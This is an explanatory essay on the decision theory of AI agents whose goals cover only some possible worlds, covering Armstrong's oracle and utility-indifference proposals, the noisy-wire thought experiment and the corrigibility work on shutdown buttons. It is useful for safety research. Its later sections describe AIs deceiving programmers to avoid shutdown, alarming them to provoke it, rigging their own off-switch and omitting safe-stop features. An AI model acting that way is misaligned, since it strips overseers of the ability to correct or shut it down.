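# How AI agents should act when evidence rules out every world they care about

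## An agent whose goal covers only some possible worlds

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on its beliefs and values. Textbook agents usually have something at stake whatever the world is like. A smaller literature in AI safety and the philosophy of probability deals with agents whose actions can affect their goal only if the world is a certain way. Such an agent has a problem when it learns that the world is almost certainly not that way, because its choices then almost certainly make no difference to its goal.

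Suppose a system forecasts grain prices. Its designers worry that it could learn to word its messages to influence the people who read them, so they write its goal to count only the cases in which nobody reads the message. If somebody reads it, the system's score is zero whatever it does, so it gains nothing by influencing the reader. Unread cases do occur occasionally, when a fault on the line erases a message. One day the system sends a preliminary forecast, and the access log then shows that an operator has opened it. The system still has an hour to work on a final figure, which an automatic scorer will grade and no person will see.

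In the forum post *An Oracle standard trick*, Stuart Armstrong recommended something close to this arrangement as a default precaution for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. The precaution takes effect before anyone reads the message. How the system acts in the hour afterwards is a separate question, and answering it requires a few concepts from probability and decision theory.

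### Four worlds and two actions

A possible world is a way things might be, described in as much detail as the problem needs. An event such as "someone read the message" is the set of worlds in which it happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the standard view is that beliefs are about such sets. Four worlds are enough for the forecasting system. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

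| World | Prior probability | Probability after the log shows "read" | Utility of checking the data | Utility of refining the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an operator read the message; the log shows "read" | 0.9000 | 0.99889 | 0 | 0 |
| B: a fault erased the message; the log shows "unread" | 0.0990 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| C: a fault erased the message; an intruder forged the log to show "read" | 0.0008 | 0.00089 | 10 | 2 |
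| D: a fault erased the message; a second fault made the log show "read" | 0.0002 | 0.00022 | 2 | 8 |

The prior probability is the confidence the system gives each world before it looks at the log. A log entry of "read" rules out world B. The standard rule, conditioning, discards the worlds that conflict with the evidence and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they sum to one. The prior probabilities of worlds A, C and D sum to 0.901, and dividing each by 0.901 gives the next column. World C remains four times as probable as world D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an intuitive reason for using one common factor, which is that evidence true in two worlds cannot by itself favour either.

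The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. "A fault erased the message" covers worlds B, C and D, which have a total prior probability of 0.1. The probability that a fault erased the message and the log shows "read" is 0.001, so the likelihood of erasure is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. The likelihood of "an operator read the message" is 100%, so a log showing "read" lowers the odds of erasure by a factor of 100, from 1:9 to 1:900.

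Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. The last two columns compare spending the hour checking the price data for tampering with spending it refining the forecast. In world C, an intruder who could forge the log may have doctored the price data too, so checking is worthwhile. In B and D the data are sound, so checking would waste the hour.

The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over all the worlds, weighted by each world's probability. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, writes it as a sum over states of the world that do not depend on the agent. This fits the example, because the message has either arrived or not by the time the hour begins. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision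 Theory* (2015), someone who rates holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff at 0, 3/4 and 1 has the same preferences as someone who rates them at 1, 4 and 5.

### Target worlds and the restricted objective

Worlds B, C and D are the agent's target worlds, the possible worlds where its actions can change its utility. In world A, its utility is constant. A restricted objective is a utility function that varies only across target worlds. The remaining probability is the probability the agent still gives to target worlds after the evidence. Here, C and D share a remaining probability of 0.00111, or one part in 901.

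Before the system reads the log, refining the forecast has an expected utility of 0.795 and checking the data has 0.206. Afterwards, these fall to 0.0036 for refining and 0.0093 for checking. Checking now has the higher expected utility, so the system will spend the hour looking for an intruder who almost certainly does not exist.

Now give the same system a different state of mind. It has ruled out world A altogether and divides all its confidence between C and D, at 0.8 and 0.2. Checking is now worth 8.4 and refining 3.2. Every target-world probability has gone up by a factor of 901, every expected utility has gone up with it, and the best action is the same. To see that this holds in general, write r for the remaining probability, c for the constant utility elsewhere, and q(w) for each target world's share of r. Then

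expected utility of action a = (1 − r) × c + r × [sum over target worlds w of q(w) × u(a, w)]

The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent compares two of them. This leaves r times the difference between their bracketed sums. A positive r cannot change the sign of that difference, so the agent makes the same choice whether r is one in 901 or one in a trillion. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use this cancellation to prove an equivalence theorem between agents that disbelieve an event and agents that merely have nothing at stake in it.

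The cancellation assumes that the agent cannot change the probability of being in a target world. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability does not depend on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). If the forecasting system could still influence whether an operator read its message, it would compare the constant c with what it expected to earn in the target worlds, and the difference would give it a reason to make reading more or less likely.

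The choice does depend on the relative probabilities of the target worlds. Swapping the probabilities of C and D makes random log faults four times as probable as forgeries, which lowers checking to 3.6 and raises refining to 6.8 on the rescaled figures. An agent with ordinary goals can be careless about whether the probability of forgery is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. But if an agent has a restricted objective, the relative probability of two remote explanations can determine everything it does, and its designers have had the least reason to get those probabilities right.

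### Small, vanishing and zero

So far the remaining probability has been small but positive, and ordinary expected utility has been enough. It is not enough when the remaining probability is exactly zero. Suppose the system's prior leaves out forgeries and log faults, with 0.9 on world A, 0.1 on world B and nothing on C or D. When the log shows "read", conditioning still works and puts all the probability on A. The remaining probability is then zero and every action has an expected utility of c, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action, and its behaviour depends on how its programmers happened to break ties.

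One might hope to rescue the agent by asking how it would act if it were in a target world after all. That requires its probability for a forgery given that the message went unread and the log shows "read". The usual ratio formula for conditional probability is

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

and here it yields zero divided by zero. Multiplying through by P(Y) does not help, since the equation becomes P(X | Y) × 0 = 0, which every number satisfies. The agent's prior probabilities therefore put no constraint at all on how it should divide its confidence between an intruder and a fault.

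In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that this is a defect in the formula as an analysis of conditional probability, because genuine possibilities can have probability zero. A dart thrown at random at a line will land on some exact point, even though the probability of hitting that point was zero. Hájek proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are possibilities to which it gives zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value. Well-designed agents can therefore have this problem too, although a bad design can make it occur where it does the most harm.

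A worse failure follows if the designers write the false belief into the prior, giving world A probability zero and world B probability one. Evidence that rules out B then has prior probability zero, and conditioning on it discards B and leaves no probability to rescale. The agent in the previous case had well-defined beliefs and lacked only a preference, but this one lacks even defined beliefs. The computer scientist Halpern (2014), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, notes that conditioning on such events is critical in game theory, though it may seem of little practical interest. The repairs Halpern compares all start the agent with more than a single ordinary probability distribution.

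A vanishing-probability event, whose probability tends to zero along a sequence of probability distributions, is an intermediate case between small and zero probability. Suppose the designers keep improving the log, so that in version n a forgery has probability 0.0008/n and a fault 0.0002/n, and the probability removed from these goes to worlds A and B. The forgery still has four-fifths of their combined probability in every version, so the agent keeps checking the data. This suggests, but does not prove, that the agent should also check the data when the probability is exactly zero.

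But suppose the improvements work better against intruders than against faults, so that forgery falls as 0.0008/n² while faults still fall as 0.0002/n. The forgery's share is then 4/(n + 4), which drops from 0.8 in the first version to 0.4 in the sixth, and from then on the system refines its forecast instead. Both sequences can end at the same distribution, with 0.9 on A, 0.1 on B and zero on the others. The action depends on which sequence led there, and the final distribution doesn't show which one did, so an argument from limits has to defend its choice of sequence.

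### Belief, behaviour and what the designer wanted

An agent's beliefs are easy to confuse with the beliefs it acts as if it had, and with what its designer wants it to do. In the original table, after the log entry, the forecasting system is 99.89% confident that an operator read its message. But it acts as if it were certain that nobody had, and 80% confident that there was an intruder. Its designers presumably wanted it to get on with the forecast.

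Such an agent shows effective disbelief, which means behaving as if an event were impossible while holding accurate beliefs about it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a coin. An agent convinced that the coin can never land heads will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that thinks heads quite possible, but gets a fixed reward whenever heads comes up, whatever it bets, will do the same, so someone who saw only the bets could not tell the two agents apart.

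The general reason, according to the economist Drèze, is that when utilities differ from state to state, probabilities and utility scales enter expected utility only as products, so choices alone do not reveal them separately. In Drèze's example, a sailor plans an ocean crossing as a storm builds. A decision theorist who knows only which bets the sailor would accept cannot tell how much those bets reflect a belief that the storm will break the mast, and how much they reflect what money would be worth to the sailor if it did.

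Two agents that act alike can sometimes act differently after new evidence if their beliefs and utilities differ. Suppose one agent starts out thinking a coin will land heads with probability 2/3, and another thinks the coin is fair but counts every gain double if it lands heads. They bet alike at first. After learning that the coin is fair, the first agent bets at even odds, while the second keeps betting as if heads had probability 2/3. A designer who wants a lasting distortion of behaviour therefore has a reason to put it in the agent's goal, which evidence about the coin doesn't change.

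Several readers of *An Oracle standard trick* disliked the idea. One argued that separating an AI's beliefs from its actions invites unpleasant failures, and predicted that a system which cared only about miracles would become catatonic. Armstrong replied that the trick changes the system's values, not its decision procedure, and so is more likely to survive if the system improves itself. Armstrong seems right about the mechanism, because the forecasting system maximises expected utility using accurate probabilities, and its beliefs guide its choice at every step. The prediction of catatonia is wrong as long as the worlds the system cares about have any probability left. If that probability is zero, all actions tie in expected utility, and catatonia is one of the many behaviours the tie allows.

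Neither side of that exchange settles whether the designer wanted this behaviour. Another reader pointed out that an oracle that predicts the future as if nobody will read its predictions is answering an odd question, and that the future it describes differs more from the real one as people come to rely on it. If traders normally act on its forecasts, for example, it will predict how the market would behave if those forecasts suddenly stopped.

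What the designer should want also depends on why the agent's objective is restricted. The designer may have restricted it deliberately, as in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), also by Armstrong and O'Rourke, where an oracle gets no reward when people see its answer. The agent may instead have started from too narrow a set of hypotheses, like an imaginary machine that is built to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe but defines diamond using a physics that turns out to be false. Or its values may be conditional, like those of a person who thinks that moral effort matters only if people have free will. A designer who restricts the objective deliberately knows in advance which evidence will cause trouble and can arrange to switch the system off before it arrives, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do with their oracle. When the hypotheses were too narrow, nobody chose which worlds the objective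 would leave out, and nobody knows which they are until the evidence points to one.

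## Working out how the agent acts on the probability that remains

### Ignoring an event and disbelieving it

The forecasting system chose once between two actions, after it had all its evidence. Most agents make many choices in sequence and learn things between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove (Theorem 13) that the same cancellation holds for a whole policy, provided the agent cannot influence the event that its goal ignores.

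The proof needs some notation. A history h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a full history H is one complete run from start to finish. A policy π picks an action after every history. Given a policy, the agent's model of the world assigns each full history a probability P(H | h, π). A reward function R gives each full history a number, which plays the part of utility. Z is the event that the agent is supposed to ignore, such as "someone read the message". Finally, N(H) is 1 if Z did not happen in run H, and 0 if it did. The remaining probability is then

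r = sum over H of N(H) × P(H | h, π)

Because Z is unriggable, r is the same whichever policy the agent follows.

Now take an agent that is convinced Z is impossible. It discards every run in which Z happens and rescales the others, so it values a policy at

D(π) = [sum over H of N(H) × P(H | h, π) × R(H)] / r

Compare an agent with accurate beliefs that receives a constant c if Z happens and R if it doesn't. It values the same policy at

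V(π) = sum over H of P(H | h, π) × [(1 − N(H)) × c + N(H) × R(H)]

The terms containing c add up to (1 − r) × c. The terms containing R are the top line of D(π), which is r × D(π). Therefore

V(π) = (1 − r) × c + r × D(π)

Neither r nor c depends on the policy. If r is positive, V is D multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order. New observations change r, but the same argument applies to the new value, so the agents still choose alike.

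This behaviour can be far from ordinary prudence, as a bet on a coin shows. In this invented example, Z is "the coin lands heads" and has a probability of 0.9. Anyone who takes the bet loses 100 on heads and wins 1 on tails.

| Agent | Value of betting | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, ordinary goal | −89.9 | 0 |
| Convinced that heads is impossible | 1 | 0 |
| Accurate beliefs, always gets 0 on heads | 0.1 | 0 |
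| Accurate beliefs, always gets 50 on heads | 45.1 | 45 |

Only the agent with the ordinary goal declines the bet. The last two agents would both say, if asked, that they expected heads, and both would take the bet. As before, the size of the constant makes no difference.

An agent that counts every gain double if a coin lands heads acts as if the odds of heads were doubled. Armstrong's forum post *Utility vs Probability* applies this equivalence between utility and probability to any event X that an AI cannot affect. In the extreme case, effective disbelief, multiplying the utility differences between actions in the worlds where X happens by zero instead of two makes the AI act as if X were impossible.

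### Where the equivalence stops

The two agents are indistinguishable as long as the target worlds have any positive probability, however small, but they differ when evidence rules out every target world. In that case r is zero, so the numerator and denominator of D(π) are both zero, and the agent that disbelieves Z has no defined expected value for any policy. The agent with the restricted objective still has a defined expected value, but it is c for every policy, so all policies tie.

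Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* recommends changing an AI's utility rather than its beliefs, because false beliefs are dangerous and may not be stable. One reader objected that if the two methods always produce the same behaviour, one cannot be safe and the other dangerous, and asked for a case where they differ. Armstrong pointed to probabilities at or approaching zero, where "I am in an impossible world" seemed a more dangerous thought than "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen". Armstrong also admitted that the preference for changing utility rested partly on a feeling, since every proposal to give an AI false beliefs had seemed to fail.

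The reader's point holds for every positive probability but not for zero, where Armstrong was right. Armstrong later argued that changing one probability means adjusting all the related ones to match. This argument is weaker because, as the reader replied, a designer can multiply the probability of every world containing X by the same factor, as ordinary evidence for X would, and the results are automatically consistent.

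A longer comment on *Utility vs Probability* discusses when changing only an agent's utility function can make it imitate another agent with different beliefs. One condition is that the imitator must give a nonzero probability to every world the other agent considers possible. Otherwise, however much weight the utility function gives such a world, that weight is multiplied by a probability of zero and has no effect.

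Armstrong had already warned of the division by zero in *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes an AI wired to explosives. Its designers want it not to care whether a certain event detonates the explosives, so they adjust its utility to make its expected utility the same whether or not the event happens. Calculating the adjustment means dividing by the probability of each outcome. If the AI worked out beforehand that one outcome was impossible, the calculation would become zero divided by zero. Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement, or failing that a coin toss in a chaotic environment, because the AI could not work out the result in advance.

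A computer can lose the ability to distinguish between policies well before the probability reaches zero. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits. If c is 1 and r is 10^−20, adding r × D(π) to c doesn't change the stored number, so all policies tie even though the theorem still implies a ranking. Setting c to zero doesn't affect that ranking, and it avoids the problem down to probabilities of about 10^−308.

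### The noisy wire

Armstrong designed a thought experiment in which such an agent makes a plan it fully expects to reverse. A wire carries a signal through a noisy gas. The signal almost always gets through, but on extremely rare occasions the gas molecules happen to move so that they erase the signal and write a random one in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle and assumes that the agent can neither cause one nor make one more likely. The agent's utility is constant except in worlds where noise has overwritten the signal, so those are its target worlds.

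Another AI, the receiver, is at the far end of the wire. It switches on if it gets one particular 100-bit code, called ON, and erases itself if it gets anything else. The operators send ON.

The agent knows this, and correctly expects the receiver to switch on. But in its target worlds the receiver gets 100 random digits, which have a 1 in 2^100 chance of spelling ON, or about 1 in 10^30. The agent therefore plans as if the receiver will almost certainly erase itself. Then ON comes out of the wire. The only target worlds left are those in which the noise that replaced the message happened to spell ON, so the agent begins to act as if that had happened. The receiver is running in those worlds, so the agent has to undo whatever it did on the assumption that the receiver would erase itself.

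The agent still has reason to act at this stage because it cannot rule out an accident. An ON signal looks the same whether it was left untouched or overwritten by noise. Noise is the only thing that can alter the signal in this story; an agent that could also suspect tampering would have to compare the two explanations. If a sensor in the gas proved that nothing had disturbed the signal, the remaining probability would be zero and the agent would be indifferent between all its actions.

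It may seem odd that the agent starts on a plan that it is almost certain to reverse. Write ε for the probability that noise overwrites the signal. There are three possibilities:

| What happens in the wire | Probability | Does the agent reverse its plan? | Do its actions affect its utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON gets through untouched | 1 − ε | Yes | No |
| Noise replaces ON with a different code | ε × (1 − 2^−100) | No | Yes |
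| Noise replaces ON with an identical ON | ε × 2^−100 | Yes | Yes |

The agent will almost certainly reverse its plan, but nearly all of that probability is in worlds where reversing loses nothing the agent values. Within its target worlds, the chance of reversal is only 1 in 2^100.

An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the calculation is. Suppose the agent can prepare to take over the receiver's job. Preparing lowers the agent's utility by 1, and taking over raises it by 10 if the receiver erases itself. If the receiver switches on, the agent can dismantle its preparations, which lowers its utility by another 1, or leave them in place, where they will interfere with the receiver and lower its utility by 5. Preparing is then worth almost exactly 9 in the target worlds, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent prepares. ON arrives, and the agent dismantles everything, for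 a total loss of 2. An agent with the same goal in every world would have foreseen this loss and done nothing. Dismantling the preparations and leaving them in place would both have to lower utility by about 10^31 to deter the agent with the restricted objective.

The agent planned from the start to prepare, and to dismantle the preparations if ON arrived, so dismantling them is not a change of mind. This plan was the best one by the agent's own standard before the signal came, and dismantling the preparations is still the best thing to do afterwards. The agent therefore has no reason to stop its later self from doing so, whereas an agent whose goals were about to change might have one.

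Armstrong suggested that designers could make an agent act as if it believed almost anything by changing what is at the far end of the wire. The agent's beliefs would be accurate, so even if it were well informed and more intelligent than its designers, there would be no deception for it to discover. Armstrong also cautioned that the agent will think very carefully about how people would react if noise really did overwrite a signal, because it cares about the worlds where that happens.

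### When the agent can influence the event

All of this assumes that Z is unriggable. If the agent can influence Z, the remaining probability depends on its policy, and the formula becomes

V(π) = (1 − r(π)) × c + r(π) × D(π)

The agent now has a reason to prevent Z if c is less than what it expects to earn in the target worlds, and a reason to bring Z about if c is more.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues analysed this incentive in *Corrigibility* (2015), using an AI with a shutdown button. Here Z is "someone presses the button", and c is the utility the AI gets for shutting down then. They proved that if c is too low, the AI will accept some loss to keep its programmers from pressing the button, for example by deceiving them. If c is too high, it will accept some loss to get the button pressed, and might do something harmful on purpose so that its programmers try to stop it.

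For an invented example, suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to the AI, that the AI receives a fixed value c if the programmers press the button, and that they will press it with probability 0.5. The AI can deceive them, which lowers that probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either action reduces the value of normal operation to 9. By the method of Soares and colleagues, the AI does better by deceiving its programmers if c is below 7.75 and by alarming them if c is above 10.25. Between those values it leaves them alone. But this safe range shrinks as the reduction gets smaller, and if manipulation doesn't reduce the value of normal operation at all, the only safe value of c is 10. The designers would then have to know how much value the AI expects from normal operation and keep c equal to that amount as it changes.

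One way to do this is to have the AI calculate the compensation itself. Soares and colleagues replace the constant with a compensation that depends on the AI's action and always makes shutdown worth what the AI would have expected without it. In the formula, this amounts to replacing c with D(π), so V(π) equals D(π) whatever r is. The AI no longer gives up anything to change the probability of a press as such. Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an AI that believes nobody will.

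An agent that can influence Z can also influence D(π), which is an average over only the runs where Z does not happen. It can raise that average by making Z happen whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the AI on heads and 0 on tails. If the AI only watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI expects 10 and builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the AI values its options as if committing to press the button after bad luck would prevent the bad luck.

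Fallenstein extended the example to an AI that buys a lottery ticket and builds a device to press its own button unless the ticket wins. Fallenstein also considered a version closer to Armstrong's original idea, in which the AI's compensation depends on a rare random failure of the shutdown signal. An AI that could influence the failure would exploit it in the same way. Fallenstein found no way for the AI to do this if the failure was independent of everything it could do or observe, but did not prove that there was none.

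Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate both the problem and this remedy with a robot at a concert. The robot hands out wristbands marking adults at the entrance and later sells drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't. It also loses 1 whenever it asks to see identification, or if a human check finds that it made a mistake with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, a visitor's apparent age is right two times in three, and humans check 1% of visitors at random. A robot that gave wristbands only to people who looked adult would earn about 0.50 per visitor. The robot instead gives one to everybody, which earns 0.99.

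The remedy is to count the robot's reward only for visitors whom a human checks. The human corrects any mistake with those visitors, so the robot can't create customers by handing out extra wristbands. For a checked visitor who looks adult, giving a wristband loses 1/3 on average, withholding it loses 2/3, and asking for identification loses 1. The robot therefore decides by appearance, which is the best it can do without bothering people. It acts as if a human will check every visitor, though it knows that 99% go unchecked.

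Two conditions are easy to miss. The robot must never learn that a particular visitor went unchecked, because it would then have no reason to refuse that visitor a drink. This cannot happen in the model, since the robot learns of a check only when the check corrects a mistake. The event must also be unriggable according to the agent's own model of the world, which Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend using wherever it differs from the truth. An agent that wrongly thinks it can influence the checks has the same incentive to try as one that can.

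### What the agent gives up in the worlds it ignores

An unriggable event removes the incentive to manipulate, but another objection still applies. When Armstrong proposed the noisy wire, one reader warned that the agent would sacrifice anything in the worlds without an accident for a gain in the worlds with one. The reader also expected the agent to try to escape if its operators had confined it. Another reader replied that the proposal was only a way to see what an AI would do if it held a false belief, not a method of confinement, and that an ordinary AI under test posed the same danger of escape. This is a fair answer about escape, but it doesn't address the point about sacrifice, which follows directly from the theorem because losses in ignored worlds don't affect the agent's comparison of policies.

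The agent's behavior is clearest in bets. Fallenstein imagined the agent offering a businessperson everything it owns if the shutdown signal gets through, in return for ten times as much if random noise blocks it. The businessperson thinks the chance of a blockage is 1 in 10^100 and gladly accepts. The agent is just as pleased, because it acts as if the blockage were certain. The signal then gets through, and the agent loses everything. Anyone who knows which worlds an agent ignores could take its resources this way. Soares and colleagues note the same weakness in Armstrong's version of indifference, which still leads agents to take bad gambles.

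Forbidding the agent to gamble would not help much, because many ordinary precautions are also bets about which world is real. Suppose the grain forecasting system finds an error in its preliminary forecast after seeing the log entry. Sending a correction would take a minute and would help only someone who had read the original. Nobody read it in the target worlds, so the system spends the minute looking for its intruder, even though it is 99.89% confident that an operator is relying on a wrong figure.

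Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for the AI with the shutdown button. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery, and could make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button. The AI will not add this feature if doing so would set back its normal work at all, however terrible the result of leaving it out. Its compensation would cover the loss if someone pressed the button, so it values its options as if no one ever would.

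The agent still won't do "anything at all" in the worlds it ignores, because it has to choose one action for all the worlds that fit its evidence, and many actions have similar results in all of them. For example, the forecasting system needs the data on its server in worlds C and D. Any action that wrecked the server in world A would wreck it in those worlds too, so the system will protect the server even in world A, which it doesn't care about. The danger is limited to actions whose results differ between the worlds the agent cares about and the worlds it ignores, such as those involving bets, corrections and shutdown mechanisms.

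This makes the noisy wire safer after ON arrives than before. Once the receiver is running, the target worlds differ from the others in little except what happened inside the wire, so an action that is good in one is usually good in the other. Before ON arrives, they differ in whether the receiver will ever start, so the agent spends resources on preparations that it will almost certainly have to dismantle.

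## Predicting whether the agent will infer a conspiracy, a coincidence or exotic physics

When ON came out of the noisy wire, the agent in Armstrong's thought experiment could act on only one explanation, noise, because nothing else in the scenario can alter the signal. Other agents may also suspect their instruments, their operators or strangers. To predict what an agent with a restricted objective will do, its designer has to work out which of these explanations is most likely among the target worlds.

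In a conspiracy, someone or something has falsified the evidence. In a coincidence, which Armstrong calls a miracle, chance alone produced the misleading evidence. In exotic physics, a different underlying reality, such as a simulation, produces the laws the agent observes. The same evidence can fit all three explanations, but they call for different actions. An agent that acts on the conspiracy hypothesis looks for culprits, while one that acts on the coincidence hypothesis mostly carries on as normal.

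### The odds between the surviving explanations

Suppose E and F are two explanations that each put the agent in a target world. After it sees some evidence e, the odds between them are

P(E | e) / P(F | e) = [P(E) / P(F)] × [P(e | E) / P(e | F)]

The first bracket compares the explanations' prior probabilities, and the second compares how strongly each predicted the evidence. The formula omits the ordinary explanation, in which the agent has nothing at stake. Disbelieving that explanation wouldn't change the comparison, because disbelief, as Armstrong and O'Rourke define it, only rescales the probabilities of the other worlds. The explanation with the largest prior times likelihood among the target worlds therefore gets the largest share of the remaining probability, even if the ordinary explanation is a trillion times more probable.

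In the forecasting system's case, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of an intruder over a log fault. Suppose its designers try to settle the matter by installing a second log, which also shows "read". Suppose too that an intruder who forged the first log has a 50% chance of forging the second, while the second log has a 1% chance of going wrong by itself. The odds are now 4 × 0.5/0.01, or 200 to 1. The system correctly becomes more confident that an operator read its message. But its behaviour depends only on the target worlds, where the second log has multiplied the odds of an intruder over a fault by fifty.

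The agent doesn't always act on the most likely explanation, because it also weighs what it could gain or lose. In the original table, checking the data beats refining the forecast by 8 if there is an intruder, and refining beats checking by 6 if there was a fault. The agent therefore checks whenever the intruder's share of the probability is above 6/14, or about 43%. When one explanation is many orders of magnitude more likely than the others, as in the next example, these payoffs rarely change the decision.

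### What the agent infers when it reads ON

In the target worlds, the agent's instrument could show ON because the noise happened to spell it, which has a probability of 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31.

Another possibility is that the noise spelled something else, the receiver erased itself, and the instrument is wrong. Both this explanation and the coincidence require noise to have overwritten the signal, so the probability of that event cancels. If the chance of the instrument giving such a false reading is one in a million (an invented number, like all the others below apart from 2^−100), this explanation is about 10^24 times as probable as the coincidence.

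The one-in-a-million figure must be the chance of a fault that displays ON specifically. An instrument that failed by displaying random digits would be as unlikely to display ON as the noise would be to produce it. But many faults are less random. For instance, the instrument might display the code that the operators typed in instead of the code that arrived.

Armstrong concluded that the agent, having seen ON, acts as if noise had replaced the signal with an identical one, and so adjusts to a running receiver. On these numbers, it instead acts as if the receiver had erased itself. The agent can either go ahead with taking over the receiver's job or dismantle its preparations for doing so. Going ahead is worth 10 if the receiver has gone. If the receiver is running, suppose that going ahead loses 5, the same as leaving the preparations in place. Dismantling them loses 1 either way. The agent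 goes ahead if the false reading's share is above 4/15, or about 27%, and here its share is almost 100%. The agent therefore tries to take over from a receiver that it correctly believes is running.

More evidence can change this. Suppose a false reading survives each independent check only one time in ten. After 24 checks, its probability is 10^−30, still slightly more than the coincidence's 8 × 10^−31. The 25th check lowers it to 10^−31, making the coincidence more likely. The false reading's share of their combined probability is then about 11%, so the agent dismantles its preparations, as Armstrong said it would.

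But the agent has almost no reason to run these checks itself. In its target worlds, the reading is almost certainly false and the first few checks will almost certainly show that, so the results are very unlikely to change its plan. If a check takes noticeable time or resources, the agent will skip it. The operators would have to supply the evidence whether or not the agent sought it.

Now add a forger who controls everything the agent sees and can therefore pass every check, with an assumed prior of 10^−15.

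| Checks passed | False reading | Undetectable forger | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^−6 | 10^−15 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 9 | 10^−15 | 10^−15 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 25 | 10^−31 | 10^−15 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 100 | 10^−106 | 10^−15 | 8 × 10^−31 |

From the tenth check on, the forger is the most probable explanation. The coincidence never becomes more probable, because both explanations predict every check's result with certainty, so no result can change the ratio of their probabilities. The forger could also be a single fault in the agent's own memory that corrupts all the checks at once, in which case the checks were never independent. A one-in-a-trillion probability of such a fault is enough by itself to keep the coincidence from ever being the most probable explanation.

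Armstrong's claim therefore holds only if the agent gives a total probability of less than about 8 × 10^−31 to the explanations that would survive every check. It is hard to see how a designer could be confident of that. A shorter code would help more than further checks. With 30 digits, the coincidence has a probability of about one in a billion. It is then more probable than either the forger or the memory fault from the start, and at the fourth check it becomes more probable than the false reading. Before the signal arrived, the agent would still plan as if the receiver were almost certain to erase itself.

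### An agent that cannot believe in Kennedy's assassination

Armstrong has described an agent that gives a prior probability of zero to anyone ever having assassinated John F. Kennedy, the US president whom Lee Harvey Oswald shot in Dallas in 1963. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the agent goes through a series of other explanations for what it learns. Its belief is false, but an agent with accurate beliefs would act the same way if it had nothing at stake in any world with an assassination, as long as some world without one had a positive probability.

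If the agent were in charge of Kennedy's security, it would send the bodyguards home, because it would believe that no assassination could happen. Immediately after the shooting, it would decide that someone had faked the films or that people had misinterpreted them, that the witnesses were deluded, and that the body belonged to a twin or an actor. It would infer a vast conspiracy to hide that Kennedy was alive. It would even count the familiar conspiracy theories about Kennedy's death as part of the cover-up, because in all of them somebody assassinated him.

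The agent then investigates, but finds no confession and no film showing that Kennedy survived. It concludes that the conspirators are extremely thorough and stops expecting to expose them. Eventually it predicts that the next piece of evidence will also indicate that Kennedy was assassinated, because conspirators who have faked everything so well until now will presumably continue.

Armstrong suggests that if the agent investigates thoroughly enough, it may stop believing in the conspiracy. It will think it more likely that Oswald fired and missed, and that Kennedy's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. Having accepted one miracle, the agent will look for others, find none, and probably conclude that there was a single unrepeatable miracle that left no physical trace. Its forecasts will then be almost the same as those of someone who believes the standard history.

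A small calculation shows why the forecasts converge. Suppose the agent starts out 99% confident that the conspirators are careless, with a 20% chance of exposing themselves each year, and 1% confident that they are perfect and never will. At first it puts the chance of an exposure in the coming year at 19.8%. After twenty years without one, it puts that chance at 10.7%, and after fifty years at 0.03%. Throughout, it stays just as certain that Kennedy survived, and only shifts its confidence from careless conspirators to perfect ones.

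The initial 1% probability of perfect conspirators also limits how wrong the agent's forecasts can be in total. The agent gives any run of uneventful years a probability of at least 1%, so it can give an uneventful year half the probability it should at most six times. In general, if a surviving explanation makes normal forecasts, the higher its prior, the fewer mistakes the agent needs to make before its own forecasts become normal.

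The last step in Armstrong's story, from conspiracy to coincidence, has the same weakness as the wire. Evidence cannot favour a coincidence over a conspiracy that predicts it equally well. But an investigation can rule out less capable conspiracies. A group that could forge one film is more probable than a group that could also forge the autopsy, the archives and the results of every later inquiry, so the best surviving conspiracy becomes less probable as the inquiries go on. Coincidence becomes the more probable explanation if that conspiracy ends up less probable than a missed shot and a spontaneously exploding head. Armstrong gives no numbers for either, and any would be hard to defend.

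In *Shit Happens*, the philosopher Mandik (2007) argues that anyone choosing between a conspiracy theory and chance is no worse off choosing chance. Conspiracy theories explain an event by what several people believed and wanted, and different combinations of beliefs and desires would explain it equally well. One theory about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for example, attributes at least seven particular beliefs, hopes and desires to a single federal agency. Mandik concludes that every conspiracy theory has an alternative that is at least as probable.

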